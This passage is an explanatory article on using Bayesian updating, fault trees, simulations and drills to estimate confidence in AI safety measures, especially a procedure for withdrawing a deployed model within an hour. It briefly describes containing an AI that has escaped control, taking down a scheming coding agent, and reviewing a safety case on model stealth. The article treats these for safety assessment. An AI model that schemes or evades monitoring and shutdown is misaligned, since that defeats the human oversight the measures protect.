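# Combining models, inspections and exercises with Bayesian updating to assess AI safety measures

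## The three kinds of evidence and how Bayesian updating joins them

An AI safety measure is a technical safeguard or organisational procedure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Examples are a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a company's procedure for taking a dangerous AI model out of service. People who rely on a measure want to know how likely it is to work when needed, but they can seldom find out just by trying it repeatedly.

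Three kinds of evidence can help assess whether a safety measure works. Engineers can build a model of the measure, such as a fault tree or a simulation, to predict how it will perform. They can inspect its design, configuration, records and staffing without triggering it. They can also stage an exercise, such as a live drill or a red-team attack (in which people try to defeat the measure on the developer's behalf), and record the outcome. Bayesian updating, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, combines all three into a single figure for confidence that the measure works.

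### Why full tests are few

In reliability engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a measure has to work. The probability of failure on demand, written X, is the unknown chance that the measure fails on such an occasion. Demands are rare for the measures that matter most, so there is hardly any track record from which to estimate X, and tests have to make up for the missing experience. Tests take money and time, and *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (Sieck and Kolsti, 2023), a guide for decision makers in US defence testing, gives these as the reasons why small samples are common in that field.

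Disruption also limits which measures can be rehearsed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures for containing an AI system that has escaped human control into three classes. The mildest includes automated kill switches and sandboxing, which a company could rehearse on an ordinary working day. The second extends to shutting down national networks and computing infrastructure. The most severe extends to cutting electrical power, with catastrophic side effects accepted in advance, and nobody will rehearse such a power cut in full. Even much smaller exercises seem to be scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), which assessed 24 countries and recommends that developers keep rollback and shutdown available, found particularly evident gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

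The system being assessed also keeps changing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that protects an AI assistant with refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. The developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours. If it tested its safeguards once a quarter, it would make about ninety updates between tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter policy at RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company with an AI coding agent. Any change to the agent's AI model version, surrounding software or permissions suspends its right to merge code until RobotCorp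 has validated the new combination. This keeps the evidence current, but RobotCorp has to gather it again after every change.

### An example: withdrawing an AI model within the hour

A hypothetical developer must be able to withdraw a deployed AI model within 60 minutes of being ordered to. It holds about four live drills a year. It wants 90% confidence that the procedure fails on at most one order in ten (X ≤ 0.1).

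On 12 June 2026 the US government issued such an order, directing Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and that complying meant disabling both models for every customer, in a deployment that reached hundreds of millions of people. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays an Axios report that officials had already contacted the company at 1pm with an order to roll the models back, and that the withdrawal began only after the formal letter. A 60-minute target could still be met when the work started if the time is counted from the letter, but had been missed hours earlier if it is counted from the first contact. Either way, a single demand provides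 little evidence about X.

For the invented developer, a fault tree would start from the failure (the AI model is still answering requests after 60 minutes) and work back to the faults that could cause it: the order goes unread, nobody on shift has the authority to act, a credential has expired, or a cloud partner's servers never receive the command. With a probability for each fault and a spread of times for each step, the developer can predict how often the whole process would take more than 60 minutes, even in conditions that no drill is likely to meet, such as an outage on a holiday weekend. But the prediction covers only the faults the engineers thought of, and any errors in their numbers carry over into it.

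An inspection is good at finding specific blockers. An inspector can compare the list of places where the AI model is supposed to run with where it actually runs, check that credentials still give the right access, and look for gaps in the duty roster. These checks take little effort, and users don't notice them. But an inspector cannot see whether parts that are each in order will work together fast enough at three in the morning.

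Only an exercise tests the whole chain. The RobotCorp case includes a procedure similar to withdrawal, a take-down that suspends the coding agent and quarantines its code once monitors confirm that the agent is scheming. As evidence for it, Barrett and colleagues specify a drill, which means triggering a real alarm, running the take-down, and recording how long the suspension takes and whether the quarantine catches everything it should. Such an exercise gives a direct observation of success or failure, but the developer gets only four a year.

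### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The simplest way to see how such different things can enter one calculation is to pit two hypotheses against each other. Suppose the withdrawal procedure is either sound, in which case it fails on 5% of orders, or weak, in which case it fails on 40%. The odds on "sound" are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is weak. Bayes' theorem then reads:

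posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express belief before the new evidence, and the posterior odds express belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the procedure is sound than if it is weak.

Suppose the developer's fault tree gives odds of 1 to 1 that the procedure is sound. An inspection then finds nothing wrong. If a sound procedure would pass such an inspection with probability 0.90 and a weak one with probability 0.45, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.45 = 2. The year's four drills are then all completed on time. A sound procedure passes a drill with probability 0.95 and a weak one with probability 0.60, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and the four ratios multiply to about 6.3.

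| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds on "sound" | Probability of "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree only | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Clean inspection added | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Four drills passed | 6.3 | 12.6 to 1 | 93% |

A failed drill has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. If the fourth drill had failed, the odds would have returned to almost exactly 1 to 1, so one failure would have cancelled the evidence from the inspection and the three passes.

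Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the procedure is sound or weak. The result also depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Kaur (2026) derives this for attacks on AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, showing that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between the hypotheses, which the attack success rate alone does not determine. The same applies to drills. If the developer announces each drill a week ahead and fully staffs the shift, a weak procedure might pass 95% of the time and a sound one 99%. Four passes would then multiply the odds that the procedure is sound by less than 1.2.

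### The beta-binomial rule

Two hypotheses are too few to assess the developer's claim that X is at most 10%. The 93% in the table is confidence that X is 5% rather than 40%, assuming no other value is possible. The developer needs a probability distribution over all values of X between 0 and 1.

The usual choice is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each value of X a weight proportional to X^(a−1) × (1−X)^(b−1). Now run n drills and count x failures (the small x is a count, the capital X the unknown probability). If the drills are independent and share the same X, the probability of that record is proportional to X^x × (1−X)^(n−x). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, the exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution:

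Beta(a, b) with x failures in n trials becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

One can therefore treat a as the count of earlier failures and b as the count of earlier successes, real or imagined, and add the new ones to them. The average of the distribution is a/(a + b), which is also the probability that the next drill fails.

If the developer starts from Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over every value of X, its confidence that X ≤ 0.1 is 10%. Four clean drills turn the prior into Beta(1, 5) and raise the confidence to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so a perfect year of drills, on its own, leaves the developer less than half sure of its claim. If one of the four drills fails, the posterior is Beta(2, 4) and the confidence is 8%. If the developer's models and inspections had instead justified a prior of Beta(1, 9), as though it had already seen one failure and nine successes, its confidence would start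 at 61% and rise to 75% after the same four clean drills.

That difference is the method's main attraction. Sieck and Kolsti point out that conventional (frequentist) statistics formally admits only the observed test data, while a prior can also include results from related systems, expert judgement and known physical limits. This flexibility is also the danger, because with only four drills a generous prior will almost entirely determine the result. One safeguard is conservative Bayesian inference, in which analysts specify only the prior beliefs they can justify and report the least favourable result consistent with them.

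Sieck and Kolsti also note that each posterior can serve as the prior for the next round of tests. The developer would start its second year with a prior of Beta(1, 5) if the procedure had not changed. If it had, the old drills should perhaps count for less.

The rule is already in use for other learned systems. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) requires a controller to land safely at least 95% of the time, forms a beta posterior from a limited number of trial landings, and bases approval on the posterior probability that the controller meets the requirement. This is the kind of confidence the withdrawal developer wants, the probability that the claim is true. A frequentist confidence level instead describes how often a method of calculation would be right over many repetitions.

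### Chance and ignorance

The one in ten in the developer's claim reflects chance variation, because even when the procedure is fully understood, some orders will arrive while the engineer on duty is stuck in a lift. The 90% reflects uncertainty about the true value of X. The beta distribution describes how large that uncertainty should be.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish the two with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the prediction, a figure that describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather.

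The same estimated chance of failure can come with very different amounts of uncertainty. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both put the chance that the next drill fails at 10%, but the probability that the procedure fails on more than one order in five is 13% under Beta(1, 9) and well below 1% under Beta(10, 90). More drills narrow the distribution but don't make the procedure more reliable. A second engineer on call would make it more reliable, but the developer would then know less about how often it fails, because the earlier drills tested a different procedure.

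### Safety cases and the missing number

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition from British defence practice in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) insist in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is decommissioned.

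The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a place for the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim, but the general format has no method for working out that confidence or revising it when a drill fails. Bayesian updating can do both, at least for claims about a single measure.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published safety case for a frontier AI system that combines a model, inspection findings and exercise results into a stated confidence in this way, though parts of the calculation exist. Clymer and colleagues come closest on models and exercises. Their hypothetical developer measures how long red-teamers need to get harmful requests past the safeguards, then feeds the result and surveyed expert judgements into a quantitative model of how many would-be attackers the extra effort deters. The developer uses this model to estimate the added risk and defends the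 estimate by arguing that each input is conservative. This strategy is reasonable, but it doesn't give a probability that the estimate is right.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an argument that an AI model could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. The researchers thought that level would be very hard to achieve for judgements about future events. They caution that the result depends on the argument's structure, and that several diverse lines of support for one claim might give more confidence than a series of components that must all hold.

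The RobotCorp case's main claim is that the coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, but the case offers little support for this number. Barrett and colleagues note that the target has no derivation or confidence assessment, and the take-down drill is still on the list of evidence to gather.

Developers' own reports mostly state their overall judgements in words rather than numbers. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader cannot tell how large this update was or check whether the evidence justified it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic rated the risks of automated research "very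 low", and judged that the report did not adequately support that rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and without these there is no definite claim to which a confidence figure could apply.

Work on other machine-learning systems has gone further. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) attaches a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and the probabilities that link them, to the points in a safety argument where evidence supports a claim. *CUBICS* (2026) combines Bayesian statistics with a calculus for uncertain opinions to update confidence in a component as operational data come in.

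*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They could have expressed the answer as a likelihood ratio, but chose a verbal scale instead. They judged that DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does poorly on those particular tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment.

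They gave three reasons for withholding numbers: the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were over whether the tests measured the right thing. The first two apply fully to a withdrawal procedure. The third matters less, because a drill either finishes within 60 minutes or does not.

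## Stating the claim and counting the tests it would need

A drill can show whether the withdrawal procedure works only after the developer has decided how fast, how reliably and under what conditions it has to work. Emergency planners have the same problem. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Jackson (2008) observed that officials mostly judge preparedness by looking back at real disasters. He proposed instead asking how confident a nation should be that its response systems will perform when needed, which he called response reliability. Answering that question requires a claim about future demands that is precise enough for two people watching the same drill to record the same result.

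### What counts as a demand

The beta-binomial rule assumes that demands are independent and share the same X, so the developer needs to define a demand in a way that makes this roughly true. In vehicle testing, a demand can be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the assumptions hold at that level (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

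The natural unit for counting tests of the withdrawal procedure is one withdrawal order. Suppose the AI model runs on 500 servers and a drill shuts them all down in time. Counting each server as a test would record 500 successes from one drill, although all 500 depended on the same engineer reading the same message.

For a filter against misuse, the demand has to be a harmful request, not just any request. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing handles 99.999% of requests correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give other measures for other systems: failure rate for those in continuous control of something dangerous, and availability for those where the loss grows with the length of an outage. They also suggest counting flight-control failures per flight rather than per hour, because the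 danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

### What counts as a failure

In the Anthropic case, it was unclear when the 60 minutes began. The invented developer can avoid this by starting the clock when a signed order reaches its duty address and stopping it when the last public access point refuses a test request. Someone outside the procedure should send the test requests, because the procedure's status page may share its errors.

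In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) work through this for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. They fix the rule for what counts as a correct decision beforehand and apply it without looking at the monitor's own score. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened otherwise. Misuse filters raise the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what a user would have done with an answer that the filter withheld.

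Their records also separate false alarms from misses. For the withdrawal procedure, a false alarm would be taking the AI model down on a forged order, and that needs a separate claim. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who log failures without recording their type can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data cautiously.

A run of passes supports a claim only if two further assumptions hold: the pass/fail check is never wrong, and testers pick each case with the probability it has in real use (*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*). If either is false, the passes may mean little. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) point out that a long run of passes could come from easy tests or from a check that missed failures.

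### Conditions, version and period

X is an average over the circumstances in which orders arrive. Suppose the procedure fails on 2% of orders in office hours and on 30% at other times. If three-quarters of orders come in office hours, X is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the developer's claim is true. If only half do, X is 0.16 and the claim is false, even though the procedure has not changed. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, warns that vehicle makers may establish a claim for one mix of roads and weather and then sell to people who drive in another. The developer can either state the mix it assumes or make a separate claim for each condition. Separate claims are safer, but each needs its own set of drills.

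If someone may try to defeat the measure, the claim must also describe that person. For a misuse safeguard, the value of X differs depending on whether the attacker is a bored teenager or a funded team with a month to work on it. For withdrawal, the developer must say whether the claim covers an order that arrives while an intruder controls its administrator accounts. If it does, some of the drills must include an intruder.

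The number of tests needed also depends on which changes count as a new version. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think this rule could reasonably be called too harsh. Taken literally, it requires restarting the tests after every change, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) consider too expensive for vehicles in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The developer can at least list in advance which changes create a new version. Retraining the AI model probably doesn't change how people withdraw it, but a new cloud partner, a new login system or a smaller night shift does.

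The period matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated demands, even when X is small. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of aircraft systems required to fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If the developer expects one order a year and X is 0.1, the chance of at least one late withdrawal in three years is 27%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the AI model could do in the extra time.

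The claim might then be that, when a signed order arrives at a random hour of the week and no intruder is present, the probability that any public access point still serves the AI model 60 minutes later is at most 0.1. This claim would apply to version 7 of the procedure until the end of 2027 or the next listed change.

### A bound on X or a clean run

The developer could have made a different sort of promise with the same drills. Instead of bounding X, it could state the probability that the next m orders will all succeed. Starting from the even prior, Beta(1, 1), and after n clean drills, that probability is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The number of drills needed depends heavily on which promise the developer makes:

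| Claim | Clean drills needed | Time at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that the next order succeeds | 8 | 2 years |
| 90% confidence that X ≤ 0.1 | 21 | 5¼ years |
| 90% chance that the next four orders all succeed | 35 | 8¾ years |

The claims in the top two rows are easy to confuse. After eight clean drills, the chance that the next order fails is 10%, but the developer is only 61% confident that X is at most 10%. The first figure is the mean of the distribution for X, and 39% of that distribution still lies above the 10% bound.

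A bound on X is better when the figure will be used in a larger risk model, because it doesn't depend on how many orders arrive. A manager deciding whether to run for another year may prefer the clean-run claim. However, that claim applies to a particular number of demands, and past success supports only a limited amount of future operation. The developer should choose between the two claims before calculating. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that an assumption that is cautious for one measure of reliability can be optimistic for another.

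### Twenty-two drills without a failure

The test count for a bound is simplest if the developer uses nothing but passed drills. If the procedure failed on exactly one order in ten, it would pass n independent drills in a row with probability 0.9^n. The developer wants such a run to be unlikely for a procedure that bad, with a probability of at most 10%:

0.9^n ≤ 0.1, which gives n ≥ 21.9

So it needs 22 drills without a failure, or five and a half years at four a year.

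This is the frequentist count. The table's figure of 21 is the Bayesian count from the even prior, and the two always differ by one in this case.

One failed drill makes the wait much longer. If the developer attributes the failure to bad luck and changes nothing, it needs 38 drills in total, with no other failure, which takes nine and a half years. If it repairs the fault, it has a new version and, strictly, the count returns to zero. Assessors of nuclear protection systems typically accept this second course, in which, as Salako and Zhao describe it, engineers take the system offline after a failure, fix it and begin a new series of tests.

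The developer could shorten the wait to under two years by drilling monthly, or cut the number of clean drills needed to 11 by accepting a bound of one in five. If models and inspections justified the Beta(1, 9) prior from the earlier example, 13 clean drills would be enough. But 13 quarterly drills take three and a quarter years, and few developers will keep a withdrawal procedure unchanged for that long.

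### Rarer failures and the road-vehicle case

For small probabilities, the number of tests needed is about 2.3 divided by the bound at 90% confidence, and about 3 divided by the bound at 95%. A bound ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as many tests.

| Bound on X | Clean tests for 90% confidence | Time at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 5.5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 57.5 years |
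| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 575.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | about 5,760 years |

Self-driving cars are the best-known case. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The research institute RAND calculated in its report *Driving to Safety* that a company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. RAND concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

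Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate by how much. Suppose engineers aim for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident before any road test that they have achieved it. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. The assessor assumes nothing else about X.

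Salako and Zhao round the numbers to a bound of 10^-8 per mile and a goal of 10^-10. The least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at 10^-10, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and 10% just above 10^-8, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test must provide a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by roughly 1 + 9.9 × 10^-9, so reaching that ratio takes ln(19/9)/(9.9 × 10^-9), or about 75.5 million, miles without a death.

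With the same rounding, 300 million miles are needed without prior knowledge, so a strong prior removes three-quarters of the driving but still leaves tens of millions of miles. A weak prior doesn't reduce the driving needed. With only 10% prior confidence that the goal is met, and the unrounded death rate, Zhao, Salako and colleagues get 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

Their formula is also very sensitive to failure. It allows the true rate to be as low as 10^-15, and a car that good would almost never kill anyone. Under the least favourable prior, a single death therefore counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good. By the same calculation, one death raises the required distance from 75.5 million miles to about 1.7 billion. No amount of driving without a death can support a bound tighter than the engineering goal, because the assessor claimed no knowledge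 of rates below it.

### What this means for catastrophic AI harms

If each quarter counts as one trial, RobotCorp would need 23,025 quarters without a disaster to be 90% confident, from that record alone, that it meets its 1 in 10,000 target. Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence for the claim, because even a coding agent with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per quarter would have about a two in three chance of going 40 quarters without one.

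Littlewood and Strigini observed that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins. For the rarest harms, then, nearly all the confidence has to come from models, inspections and knowledge of the design, and the result depends mainly on how likely those sources are to be wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an analysis that puts the chance of an accident at 10^-7 per mission, with a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10^-2. The probability to act on is 0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2, or about 10^-3. Lowering the analysis's estimate from 10^-7 to 10^-9 would leave that figure almost unchanged.

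Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, an argument for a weaker bound that would hold even if the main analysis failed. If independent facts showed that the accident rate could not exceed 10^-4, the overall figure would fall to about 10^-5. For an AI developer, a tested withdrawal procedure can serve as the backup. The claim that it works is modest enough for drills to support, and the procedure limits the harm if the argument that the AI model is safe is wrong.

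Developers can test some AI safeguards many thousands of times. Running 23,000 harmful prompts through a classifier can take an afternoon, and that many tests can support a bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate, provided that the prompts resemble what real attackers will send. Red-team benchmarks seldom establish this resemblance.

### Claims that no test can settle

Some ways of wording or measuring a claim put it beyond the reach of any number of drills:

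- The developer reports coverage instead of a probability. It may have rehearsed every step in its manual and still not know how often the whole procedure fails. In their 2025 article on scenario testing, Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to vehicle tests that tick off a catalogue of scenarios.
- It counts repairs. Thirty fixed faults may barely change X if each would have caused trouble once in several thousand years.
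- It tracks a convenient substitute. Vehicle companies publish how often human drivers take over, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, caution that treating this as a safety measure encourages companies to improve the number rather than the car. A median withdrawal time of 35 minutes is similarly compatible with one order in five running past the hour.
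- It sets the pass mark after the drill, so that a withdrawal completed in 63 minutes becomes a pass because the delay was "an artefact of the exercise".
- It limits the claim to "normal conditions" without defining them, and can then dismiss any failed drill as abnormal.
- It makes the claim about "the current procedure", whatever that happens to be, so that nobody can tell which drills belong in the count.

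## Building a model of the measure and deciding how far to trust it

Waiting for 22 clean drills is impractical, so the developer has to get much of its confidence from other evidence. A model can provide some of that evidence by predicting how the whole procedure will perform from what engineers know about its parts. The calculation is usually easy, but it is harder to judge how far off the prediction may be.

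### Fault trees

Engineers call the failure at the top of a fault tree the top event. They work down from it to basic events, which are faults whose probabilities they can estimate directly. The levels are connected by OR gates, where any one of the lower events is enough to cause the higher one, and AND gates, where all of them have to happen.

For the withdrawal procedure, the top event is a late withdrawal, and the developer puts three faults under an OR gate:

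| Fault | Probability per order |
|---|---|
| The order does not reach anyone with authority to act | 0.02 |
| The shutdown script misses some servers | 0.022 |
| The engineer's credentials are missing or expired | 0.03 |

The procedure works only if none of the three faults occurs. If the faults are independent, the probability that none occurs is 0.98 × 0.978 × 0.97 = 0.93, so the tree predicts that X is about 0.07. Adding the three fault probabilities gives 0.072, which is slightly too high because it counts an order twice when two faults affect it.

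The 0.02 for authority comes from an AND gate. The duty manager fails to answer in time on 10% of orders and the deputy on 20%, so both fail on 2% of orders (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), again if their failures are independent.

The parts of a measure are much easier to test than the whole. The tree turns the results of quick, frequent checks, such as trying the credentials every morning, into an estimate of how likely the rare event is.

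Assuming independence does little harm under the OR gate. If the three faults tended to occur together, the total would be lower than 0.07, and could be as low as 0.03. Under the AND gate, dependence raises the total instead, and by more, because a backup helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as what it backs up. If the deputy fails to answer whenever the manager does, the authority branch rises from 0.02 to 0.1 and the total to 0.146, which contradicts the developer's claim. A weaker dependence is quite plausible, since both people may rely on the same paging service. If that service is down 2% of the time, the branch rises to 0.04 and the total to 0.089.

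Even with independent faults, 0.07 leaves little room under the 10% limit. The claim becomes false if credentials are missing on slightly over 6% of orders instead of 3%, or if the tree omits another fault with a probability slightly over 3%.

### Simulations

A fault tree treats each fault as present or absent, but a withdrawal can also run late because several steps each take somewhat longer than planned. A simulation allows for this by giving every step a range of possible durations. The computer draws a duration for each step, selects at random which faults occur, adds up the time and records whether the total exceeds 60 minutes. Repeating this many times is called the Monte Carlo method. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan call it the simplest way to find out how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output, in a 2001 paper quoted in UQ4covid's *Uncertainty quantification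 (UQ) glossary*.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 simulated withdrawals finish late. The estimate of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.008, which 100,000 runs would reduce to 0.0008. But the standard error measures only the sampling error in the simulation's estimate. If credentials were missing on 15% of real orders and the developer had entered 3%, a million runs would still give about 0.07, while nearly one in five real orders failed.

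A thousand runs therefore do not add a thousand observations of the world. If the developer entered them into the beta-binomial rule as though they were drills, starting from Beta(1, 1), it would be more than 99.9% confident that X ≤ 0.1 without having held any drills.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) use simulation to turn Jackson's earlier idea of response reliability into a working method. They express reliability as the probability of delivering at least a given level of performance. Analysts map the functions the response has to perform, list what could go wrong with each, and estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would reduce performance.

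In their worked example, 300 responders each have time to treat about five people, so the planned maximum is 1,500 patients. The researchers list ten possible failures, including missing supplies, heavy traffic and an absent leader. Each failure either stops the response or slows it down, and some can happen only at the start while others can happen at any time. A late failure does less damage because responders have already treated many of the patients. The researchers simulate 1,000 operations and plot the share that treated at least a given number of people. Reliability is very high up to about 1,000 patients and still above 90% at 1,200 to 1,300, but it falls steeply as the number of patients approaches the planned maximum.

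The failure probabilities behind that curve are "notional", mostly midpoints of ranges, such as 5 to 10%, that the researchers chose for illustration. The curve is smooth because they ran the simulation many times, so its smoothness is not evidence about real emergencies. RAND's team could not take the analysis as far with real data, which came from 70 after-action reports on 65 operations. The team found that the reports would have been much more useful if they had included some estimate of how serious each problem was.

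The withdrawal developer can avoid that difficulty by logging how many minutes each fault adds, in drills and in real orders. It can also plot its own curve of the predicted chance of finishing within the hour against the number of places where the AI model runs. A procedure that works for three data centres may not work for thirty, and the curve can help the developer learn this before it signs the contracts.

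People also improvise when something fails. An engineer with an expired credential may call a colleague who has a valid one, so a tree that counts every expired credential as a failed withdrawal will overestimate the chance of failure. RAND recommends estimating how much of a failure's effect would remain after people had adapted to it. This is harder to estimate than the probability of the fault, because it depends on who is on shift and how well they know one another.

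Nuclear security relies on simulation because nobody can stage realistic armed attacks on a site often. A common calculation multiplies the probability that guards interrupt the attackers in time by the probability that they then defeat them. Analysts estimate the first by comparing how long the attackers still need after sensors detect them with how long the guards need to arrive. They estimate the second with combat simulations. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the site's defences have a 72% chance of stopping an attack. Simulations can also expose a flawed exercise, as they did at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where guards who had seen the attack scenarios in advance did suspiciously better than predicted.

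### Bayesian networks

Shared causes such as the paging service are awkward to fit into a fault tree, but a Bayesian network is designed to handle them. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst gives each node without incoming arrows a probability for each of its possible states, and gives every other node a table of these probabilities for each combination of its causes' states. When the analyst enters an observation at any node, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities at all the others.

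For the withdrawal procedure, the developer would draw one arrow from the paging service to the duty manager and another to the deputy. If the service is down, neither can answer. If it is working, the manager misses 10% of orders and the deputy misses 20%, independently, as before. The network then gives the probability that nobody answers as 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04.

The developer can also use the same network to infer causes from effects. If neither person answers in a drill, the probability that the paging service was down rises from 2% to 0.02/0.0396, or 51%, so the developer should check the service before retraining anyone.

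*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for a larger problem, deciding when an AI model adds intolerably to the risk of cyberattack. The paper proposes breaking the verbal thresholds in developers' safety frameworks into measurable variables, such as the quality of the attack code an AI model writes, then filling in the probabilities from red-team results, incident data and expert judgement. It illustrates the approach with phishing. In such a network, a safety measure such as withdrawal would be one node among many, and X would be an entry in its probability table.

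Where data are scarce, they suggest treating an expert's estimate as though it came from an imaginary dataset whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Field data then update the estimate. If the expert is overconfident, the imaginary dataset is too large and gets too much weight relative to the field data, as with the imagined counts in a beta prior.

Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulations, which they say typically need established historical data. But a simulation can also run on expert guesses, and using a network doesn't make those guesses any better. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about the threats, and that security companies may overstate the dangers that help sell their products.

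They also report a limitation of an earlier set of networks for AI-assisted attacks, which drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Such networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. A network's structure also needs regular review, because updating changes only the probabilities at existing nodes. If attackers invent a new route, someone has to notice it and add a node for it.

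### Updating a prediction with simulator runs

Nuclear engineers have tried combining a model's prediction with a handful of observed exercises. *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities* (Groth, Smith and colleagues, 2013) starts from SPAR-H, a method that more than 70 US nuclear plants use to estimate how often operators make errors. SPAR-H multiplies a base error rate, 0.001 for carrying out an action, by factors for eight conditions, including the time available, stress, training and the quality of written procedures. With barely adequate time (a factor of 10), high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and poor procedures (5), the estimated error rate is 0.2. A correction for cases with several adverse conditions lowers this to 0.167 and also keeps estimates below 1.

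The observations came from experiments that the Halden Reactor Project ran in 2010 on a training simulator at a US plant. Four crews took part in four emergency scenarios, but a simulator breakdown left fifteen runs instead of sixteen.

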